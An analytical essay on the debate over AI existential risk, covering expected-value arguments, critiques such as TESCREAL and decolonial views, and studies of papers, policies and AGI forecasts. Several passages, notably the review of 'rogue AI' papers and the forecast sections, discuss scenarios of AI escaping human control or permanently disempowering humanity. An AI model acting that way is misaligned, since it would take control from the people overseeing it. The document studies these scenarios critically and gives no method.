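The weight given to future people can greatly change the result. The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom supposes that the Earth could support at least a billion people for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected lives, or ten billion. Bostrom's own example is a cut a hundred times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point, which is worth 100 million expected lives. If only the eight billion people now living count, a cut of one in a million is worth 8,000 expected lives.

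Suppose a health programme with the same budget is certain to save a million lives. The programme loses by a factor of 10,000 if future people count, and wins by a factor of 125 if they don't. The facts are the same in both cases, so the ranking here depends entirely on a moral assumption, consistent with the values claim.

Bostrom openly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He says he is working with a simplified version of one class of moral theories and isn't trying to settle which theory is right. Cremer and Kemp are a little unfair to him when they quote him as saying that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, because they leave out the words that introduce the claim, "One might consequently argue".

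He also gives a much larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, which assumes that most minds will run on computers. He calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, a policy that cuts existential risk by 10⁻²⁰, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, is worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually give 10³⁰, so he understated the value by a factor of ten billion. Since an error that large doesn't change his conclusion, the answer depends mostly on the assumed size of the future, and evidence about the risk hardly affects it.

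Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are inflated. An example with invented numbers shows one way they can be, even if future people count fully. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity survives for the whole billion years. Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every later one, and that each century contains eight billion lives. If humanity survived this century, it would last four more on average. Getting through this century would therefore secure an average of five centuries of life, including this one, or 40 billion lives. A one-in-a-million better chance of doing so would be worth 40,000 lives, and the health programme would again be the better choice. To reach ten billion, a longtermist also has to forecast that the risk will soon fall to almost zero and stay there.

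### A case that counts only the living

People who worry about AI can make their case without counting future generations. If the chance of extinction from AI is several per cent, a policy that cut it by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people alive today (0.01 × 8 billion). That is 80 times as many as the health programme would save. The calculation assumes that lives add up, and that a small chance of saving many people can be better than the certainty of saving fewer. But governments often reason this way about floods and epidemics, and nobody has to be a longtermist or a transhumanist to accept it.

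The table compares an AI policy with the programme that is certain to save a million lives.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives, counting only the living | Expected lives, counting 10¹⁶ future people | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 trillion | AI policy on either count |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | 1.25 trillion | A tie if only the living count |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion | Depends on who counts |
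| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 100,000 | Health programme on either count |

The moral disagreement affects which policy to prefer only if the AI policy lowers the probability of extinction by between one in ten billion and one in 8,000. If the reduction is larger, someone who cares only about people alive today should also prefer the AI policy. The dispute is then about how likely extinction is and how much a given policy could reduce the risk. A 5% risk that nobody knows how to reduce is little reason to fund a policy, though it may be a good reason to fund research.

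In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan says that longtermists and their critics really disagree about facts. According to Brennan, people who organise their lives around the danger of AI generally expect very capable systems soon, and don't argue from a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by a vast future. This accurately describes people who think the risk is several per cent. But Brennan goes too far in adding that philosophy doesn't really enter into it, because the whole question depends on philosophy for anyone who thinks the available policies would reduce the risk by only one in a million.

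There is no agreed method for choosing between those figures. AI researchers give probabilities in surveys, but they are judging machines that nobody has built. Cremer and Kemp complain that this lack of evidence can even make AI rank higher among risks, because nobody can yet rule out the speculative ways it might kill everyone, whereas data limit what anyone can say about climate change. Bostrom argues that a danger can be hard to quantify without being negligible, and that a person who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion should treat it as unsafe, even if it turns out to be empty.

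### How much evidence a grave danger needs

Price argues that people who want to set aside a danger of extinction need a much stronger case than people who want to study it, because wrongly ignoring the danger would be so harmful. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home one who did would be far worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person would be worse. Experts who dismiss the danger must also allow for the chance that they are wrong. NASA's managers, for example, said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100.

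On this reasoning, someone could demand almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the size of the promise outweighs the tiny probability that it is true. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but critics dispute those probabilities, so the reply only persuades someone who already gives them some credit. Cremer and Kemp prefer a plausibility threshold that would stop the field spending its resources on highly improbable events.

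These positions are easier to reconcile if whether a risk deserves attention is treated separately from how much money it should get. At Price's crude limit of one in ten million, the expected loss is 800 of today's lives. That could justify some research, but the research wouldn't take priority over a programme certain to save a million people. His principle also applies to remedies, so people should take seriously even slight evidence that a worldwide surveillance system might make a dictatorship permanent.

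### Losses that humanity survives

Some critics care most about catastrophes that don't threaten humanity as a whole. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called a global disaster "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it. One of his examples was a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, which he said would be extremely horrible and could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. Even so, his scheme puts the destruction of an entire people in a less serious class than a permanent halt in technology, although that people would not share in humanity's recovery.

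Many writers on the Global South object to something close to this. They start from losses that colonialism has already caused, much as the Bariloche modellers started from existing poverty. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) treats the injustices of AI as a continuation of colonial ones, and counts oppressed groups inside rich countries as part of the Global South. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) reports Birhane's argument that the motives behind algorithmic practices mirror those of colonialism, with corporations now doing the exploiting.

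The computer scientist Timnit Gebru studies the people in poorly paid, insecure jobs on whom the AI industry depends, many of them in the Global South. She told TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is part of a concerted effort to hide what is going on. If she is right, a story about a machine that acts alone can hide its workers whether it ends in utopia or extinction. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* includes the related argument that institutions often fail to foresee AI's "unintended consequences" because they have so little contact with the people who will suffer them.

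Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that what counts as the worst case depends on culture. They describe one that doesn't require superintelligence, in which rich countries and their companies write the rules for AI and everyone else depends on how those rules define rights and needs. Part of the damage would be "hermeneutical injustice", in which people can't make an experience understood because their group has had too little part in forming the shared ideas that would explain it. This convincingly explains how an official list of risks could omit a harm. It works less well for extinction, which people can recognize as a harm whether or not they share an American developer's idea of intelligence.

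Most of the world's eight billion people live in the Global South, so most victims of extinction would too. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) includes existential harms in its definition of AI safety and notes that some AI risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that some countries in the Global South could help govern catastrophic AI risks, partly for technical reasons and partly because of the "soft" roles such countries usually play in difficult global problems. Concern about extinction is therefore compatible with concern about colonial injustice.

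A rule that admits only observable harms can exclude one of the main things that anti-colonial critics fear, along with extinction. *Astra* (2026) sorts the risks of AI systems in India into 37 classes and excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative given how India uses AI at present. The same test excludes "digital colonialism", the concentration of data, computing power and intellectual property in a few foreign jurisdictions, unless it shows up as a safety incident in a particular Indian system.

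It is also unclear how much talk of extinction keeps ordinary readers from seeing other AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news from 27 countries and found that societal risks got the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, above environmental risks. The sample relied on English-language news, so it may miss what many people in the Global South read.

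### TESCREAL

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace both the existential framing and the race to build AGI to the same set of ideas. They call it TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want new kinds of minds to settle space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence within decades. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to improve how people reason.

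*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, argues that the moral outlook behind much of the pursuit of AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children. It argues that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for poor and disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also argues that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. According to a summary by Globaia, the argument is about ideologies, and many people who work on AI do not realise how close they are to them.

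The origins of an idea don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to look for racial bias in software. The claim that eugenic attitudes survive among AGI's developers is more serious than the argument from origins, because such attitudes could explain harm that people suffer today, but it needs evidence about those developers and their products. Neither argument affects the calculation that counts only people alive today, because that calculation doesn't include posthumans.

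The movements grouped under this label also disagree about what to do. Brennan points to Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who take opposite sides on whether to pause AI. Brennan grants that the label captures something, since both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, which a foreigner might need explained, but that belief doesn't reveal how an American votes.

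Torres has called the futures that accelerationists and effective altruists want "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but it is a poor guide to present policy. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky on whether to build AGI now than either is to Andreessen.

Brennan also accuses Torres of treating philosophers' thought experiments as plans. Longtermist philosophers discuss Pascal's mugging mostly because they want to avoid its conclusion, and large funders such as Open Philanthropy have supported charities that help people alive today as well as work on the long-term future. This is a fair defence of how most of them behave, but it doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, who worry about what someone else might do with the same reasoning.

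Gebru and Torres's better argument doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry. They consider AGI inherently unsafe because it has no defined scope. An engineer can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but nobody can list every use of a machine that is meant to do anything. A researcher who fears extinction could fully agree.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the two kinds of danger are so separate. What she calls the decisive hypothesis is that an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

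For example, automated propaganda might destroy trust in elections while AI-assisted attacks weaken banks and power grids and mass surveillance turns citizens against their governments. None of these alone would end civilisation, but each could make the others worse. A financial crisis or a war that a healthier society would have survived might then cause a general collapse.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a severe shock this century. If a resilient society has a 1% chance of collapsing for good when the shock comes, the total risk of collapse is 0.1%. If accumulated damage from smaller harms raises that chance to 30%, the total risk is 3%. The smaller harms have added 2.9 percentage points, though none of them could have caused the collapse alone.

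If Kasirzadeh is right, work against disinformation or surveillance can also reduce existential risk, so for harms like these there is largely no need to choose between addressing present harms and future ones. Cremer and Kemp reach a similar view from disaster research. They ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction, and think it naive to ask whether a single hazard is existential. Ord's framework partly allows for this, since he would devote some resources to lesser catastrophes that make existential ones more likely. Like the harms Kasirzadeh describes, the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual, but it needs no final shock to become existential.

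Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so governments can't yet use her account to identify which harms are bringing society closer to collapse. Her account also gives critics only part of what they want. A biased hiring program might ruin thousands of careers without making any country more likely to fall apart. The accumulative hypothesis would then give no reason to fix the program, and the case for fixing it would have to rest on the harm to the people it turned down.

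## Which futures appear in papers and policy documents

Critics of AI narratives often support their case with a few striking quotations. A systematic reading is more convincing because the researcher chooses a set of texts and asks the same questions of each: who is speaking, whom they speak about, and which futures never come up. Such a reading still can't show how the texts affected what anyone did, and its findings depend on the researcher's choice of texts and existing beliefs about AI.

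### Catastrophe in academic journals

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed academic papers about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched two large indexes of scholarly journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They got 233 results and kept 81, all in English, after removing duplicates and papers that didn't focus on existential risk. At least two of the three read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and what economic, political and material conditions it assumed.

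Most authors were computer scientists and engineers, and they often cited Bostrom. Many treated AI as a rival that would overtake humans, and a considerable share defined dangerous AI partly by consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Probabilities and dates were common. Leonard Dung, for example, argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost nobody discussed the chips, data centres, investors and political conditions that such an AI would need. Leggett was an exception, comparing runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

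Stories in which AI advances by itself leave out the people responsible for building it. Gebru similarly complains that tales of sentient machines hide the workers behind them. Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. But that doesn't follow from the omission. Including the conditions these stories leave out could make a catastrophe seem less likely, as Thorstad argues when he points to the physical limits on ever denser chips, or more likely, if rivalry leads companies to skip safety tests. The argument that Swoboda and colleagues lay out doesn't depend on machines being conscious, so weak speculation about consciousness doesn't count against it.

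The reviewers are also suspicious of numbers. They argue that giving a precise figure makes an author look like an expert, and that saying a measure would cut the risk by some percentage implies that somebody should adopt it. Both points are fair, but figures don't always encourage alarm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose paper is in the sample, suggest that AI agents built on language models could bring the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI down to about 0.05%. Readers can also hold an author to a number, whereas "possible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

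Bareis and colleagues report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", without counts. They published their list of papers, so another team, preferably one with different views, could code them again. Having two people read each paper catches mistakes, but colleagues who share an opinion may overlook the same things. The search also left out the blog posts, books and commentaries where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and the reviewers acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish in other journals.

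A critic's view of the technology can also affect which futures they dismiss. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) examines a dozen popular ideas about AI, such as that it is neutral or will cause mass unemployment, but does not claim to map such ideas systematically. Rehak counts large language models among systems built for one specific task area, although a single model can translate a letter and write a computer program. A reader who thought these models fairly general would be less likely to dismiss talk of AGI as a myth.

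### Stories about what governments should do

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups with competing stories about AI: people who fear extinction, accelerationists who want AI developed as fast as possible, and critical scholars who concentrate on present harms. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group: *The Problem* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, and DAIR's 2022 statement of its research philosophy. The table summarises their findings on four dimensions.

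| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence could wipe out humanity | Growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who should have power | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | Affected communities |
| Role of technology | Speeds up discovery but may escape human control | Solves every material problem | Is political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
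| What people can change | Only drastic global action prevents disaster | Free markets bring prosperity if regulators stay out | Injustice continues unless people redistribute power |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three stories are deterministic, because each treats AI's future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. But MIRI, like the people who called for a pause in 2023, thinks governments can still prevent the disaster, and wants an "off switch" for superintelligence development. The three texts do all present only one bad future, one good future and one way to reach the good one. It is fair to criticize manifestos for this, though one text can't show what a whole group believes.

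They then look for similar assumptions in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance. Biden's executive order used thresholds of computing power, an approach they think wrongly equates scale with danger. Brazil treats AI as a requirement for economic progress, Russia as a way to depend less on Western platforms, and China as a tool for modernisation and social stability. Extinction plays little part in those three plans.

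Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. Some of the policies may have simpler explanations: officials might choose a computing threshold, for example, because they can measure it before anyone has used the system. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that critical scholars' work informed the AI Act. If so, fear of extinction has not crowded out people concerned with present harms everywhere.

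They also summarise two earlier studies of policy documents. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) found that documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, so governments were already describing AI as inevitable before ChatGPT made AGI a popular subject. Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to a draft of the AI Act and found that different groups disagreed about what AI is and how far the law should guide it.

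Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer "pragmatic" regulation, in which officials run trials, record harms and revise the rules. They point out that nuclear regulators learned from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that people who fear extinction would object that nobody could revise the rules after losing control of a superintelligence, but they leave that question open. Their case against the manifestos therefore depends partly on a dispute that already divides the groups they compare.

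### The race as an argument against rules

Officials and companies also tell a story about national rivalry, in which a country must win the race for AI and so must avoid rules that slow its developers. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He draws on selected speeches, hearings and company submissions rather than a coded sample.

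Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. China's ambassador to the United Nations later accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony".

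The quotations from each country describe the other mainly as a threat and hardly mention a future in which both slow down. *The Compulsory Imaginary* holds that people who tell AGI stories leave out alternatives rather than argue against them. Cruz is an exception, because he named the European alternative in order to reject it.

Abiri shows that people used the race as an argument against regulation, but not how often they did so or whether it changed the outcome. As in the earlier game, a government that wanted light rules anyway could cite its rival as an excuse. The argument has also sometimes failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Proponents said the United States needed the ban to beat China, but it didn't become law. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments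 and political controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of the rules.

The argument does not depend on AGI either. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

The race story and the extinction story are different agendas, though critics sometimes treat them as one. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Vance, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Vance complained of too much regulation, and Andreessen's manifesto describes concern about existential risk as an enemy of progress. Abiri uses the danger of uncontrollable AGI to argue for stronger rules. He cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in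 which leaked models can erase safety advantages and a faster race leaves less time for diplomacy. Bareis and colleagues found political conditions of this kind missing from the journals.

Some executives combine the two stories. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Anyone who believes both claims has a reason to regulate the leading American companies and a reason not to stop them. This combination supports the authority claim better than a warning of extinction alone.

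### Everyday futures

Before ChatGPT, some scholars thought that dramatic stories about AI were hiding ordinary ones. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 academics in computing, social science, literature and other fields about which AI stories were dominant and which were missing.

The interviewees thought too many stories were about robot uprisings, superintelligence and technology companies that promised to solve everything. They wanted more stories about uses such as farming, postal sorting, medicine and art, and about bias and racism. One expected many AI stories to be boring. Another asked who counts as "we" when people discuss what "we" want from AI. For example, one interviewee with very poor eyesight longed for self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea.

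Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Their interviewees thought dominant narratives distracted the public, but measuring that would require experiments on readers. Some of the opinions also reflect the AI systems of the time. One scientist dismissed the threat to jobs and humanity because AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrowly defined tasks, which is harder to say of today's language models.

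Everyday uses of AI were missing from the stories these academics had in mind, but they were easy to find in World Health Organization (WHO) reports. In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) examined all eight reports from the WHO's foresight exercises between 2021 and 2024, coding them alone and without software. He classed a passage as "strong" if it presented AI as human-like, superintelligent or a powerful outside force, and as "weak" if it described a particular use in context. He counted 34 weak passages and three strong ones. Another 14 presented AI as something that would make other innovations possible.

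The three strong passages were quite mild. Two were the same text, which said that AI and other new sciences brought both opportunities and risks to health, and the third was a list entry about a fourth industrial revolution. No report raised the possibility of superintelligence. The weak passages covered diagnosis, drug discovery and the management of outbreaks, usually with warnings. For instance, software that helps doctors make decisions had so far brought small to moderate benefits, and the WHO worried about its cost, about biased algorithms, and about poor data in countries without the right infrastructure.

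The WHO is the named author of these reports, and 20 to 30 experts took part in each of three stages. Tucker argues that the WHO used the experts to legitimise its priorities, and that it defended its authority against technology companies by concentrating on manageable uses. He may be right, but he couldn't see which ideas the WHO had rejected. A health agency would have good reason to study diagnosis rather than superintelligence even if nobody had challenged its authority.

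The absence of superintelligence also doesn't mean that the experts considered the danger and dismissed it. Six of the eight reports date from 2021 or 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The process removed anything that seemed unlikely or had little impact, and most of the remaining uses were 5 to 10 years away. It would probably have excluded an enormous disaster that had only a small chance of happening.

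### Futures from other traditions

*Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that technology culture has pushed aside Indigenous, feminist and Black traditions of imagining the future. People who began from a different story might first ask who builds a technology, what they build and who bears the consequences. But some accounts from outside Silicon Valley, such as the African agenda for AI safety, don't reject its fears.

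*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that drew on feminist ideas, including that people always know the world from a particular position. The organisers put participants into groups of seven to nine, mixed by sector, affiliation and background. The groups first imagined desirable futures ten years ahead, the values behind them and AI's role in them. They then turned these visions into action plans in eight areas. This approach lets people start from what they want instead of reacting to what a company says is coming, but a group that imagines only desirable futures may give little thought to dangers.

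Several Indigenous projects begin with a particular people and place, though they concern data and augmented reality rather than AI. *The Rose Garden Is a Cemetery* (2026) describes an augmented-reality tour. Ohlone community members chose its five messages and narrate its stops. The paper also mentions plans for Taewaloni, a database that would be led by a Masewal community and based on that community's relationship with the land as a living entity. It warns designers not to invent a generalised Indigenous community, because respectful practice differs between communities. A report on AI's future would make the same mistake if it added a single "Indigenous perspective".

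DAIR's research philosophy applies similar principles to AI. Community members take part from the first idea to publication, and DAIR holds that researchers should pay them for this work. Researchers choose what to pursue based on the community's needs rather than market demand or technical possibility. People can also refuse to build a harmful system.

Oldenburg and Papyshev say that DAIR is the only one of their three narrators to make refusal central, but MIRI's proposed halt is also a refusal to build something. MIRI looks to governments to refuse together, while DAIR looks to the people a system would affect. A community could keep facial recognition off its own streets without being able to stop a distant laboratory from training a superintelligence, and a worldwide treaty against superintelligence could still allow facial recognition.

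## Who forecasts AI, and what their answers depend on

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from a mass survey of researchers, a panel of invited experts, a website open to the public, and scenarios written by a few specialists. Their dates range from the late 2020s to the end of the century. To test the authorship claim, that the influential forecasts come from a narrow group, we need to know who answers each set of questions and how much the answers would change with different people or different wording.

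### The invitation lists

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the roughly 20,000 people invited, 2,778 took part. Because everyone invited had published technical papers, the list included few economists, philosophers or officials. But it was much broader than the AI safety community, since people can publish at these venues without being worried about AI.

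According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, only about one in ten of the researchers on the list were women, and they responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Those who did respond expected powerful AI earlier than average and put the risk of extinction or disempowerment higher. Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that people who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than people who had studied in North America. Early forecasts are therefore not limited to the US, although a first degree doesn't show where somebody works now.

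AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its researchers think the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. These staff are the people critics most suspect of setting the agenda.

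The survey's funding fits the authorship claim better. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. AI Impacts replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey budget goes to respondents. It pays them about $50 each so that people who would otherwise ignore the email will answer.

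The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its experts instead. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, has more than 300 of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, generalists who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics. When the institute introduced the panel, it broke down the membership by profession and employer, but not by country or gender. The policy organisations with the most members are all American or British, but their outlooks vary. They include RAND and AI Now, a persistent critic of the AI industry.

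Anyone can register and forecast on the website Metaculus, so its forecasters are self-selected. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the other extreme. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes his colleague Thomas Larsen, who came from MIRI. Of these forecasters, this group fits the authorship claim best.

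Interviews with insiders draw on an even narrower group. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee put the chance of extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that the sample over-represents safety teams.

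The table gives each group's most recent date for a 50% chance. The institute published its figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and the Metaculus date comes from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. The last row covers 59 people, mostly leaders in AI safety and existential risk, who answered a questionnaire before a summit in February 2026 and agreed to share their answers.

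| Forecasters | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
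| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |

The authorship claim has some support, because people in the AI safety community expect AGI about ten years earlier than the wider field expects machines to do every task. But Metaculus users, who need no credentials, agree with the insiders, and the superforecasters, who mostly have no career in AI to protect, gave a slightly earlier date than the experts.

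### How a question moves the date

The first two rows of the table come from the same survey. In the 2023 round the gap between their dates was wider, with 2047 for one and 2116 for the other. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so differences between the respondents can't explain the 69-year gap.

Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers would adopt. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

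They don't know why it comes so much later. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, people also had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 leaves out a large part of the result.

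A smaller change in wording also changed the forecast date. AI Impacts gave some people a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach it, and gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, which is 2040 counting from 2023. The second group's answers implied 34 years, or 2057.

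Under a weaker definition, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said that it already existed. The poll is too small to be a good guide to how common this view is, but someone could hold it and still not expect machines that do everything until 2042.

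A forecast date may also depend on a condition. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so a newspaper would be wrong to report an even chance by then.

The institute made a related mistake itself. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. A critic pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, and had not been asked how likely each scenario was. A pollster who expects a candidate to get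 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario might give it almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

The critic also noticed that panellists had no option below slow progress, so the slow scenario would be the closest match even if AI fell well short of it. A grant-maker who had recommended a large grant to the institute replied that the inaccuracy seemed slight. The institute changed the text anyway in November 2025, and now describes 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. One of the forecasters admitted misreading the result in the same way, which suggests that the question was too complicated.

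### Did worried people answer more often?

The most quoted result of the 2023 survey was that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American reported several objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from a "doomer" perspective, and some assumed that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction gave no mechanism for it.

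Dietterich is right that one question made this assumption, but other respondents' answers suggest that it didn't inflate the result. On that question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts also asked three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment without the assumption, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, since respondents with no mechanism in mind may be reporting a mood more than a forecast.

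Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to AI Impacts' choice of venues, which left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. People who specialise in present harms therefore had less chance of being heard. She also suspected that people with full inboxes, like her, would ignore the invitation, while those keen to be heard would accept it.

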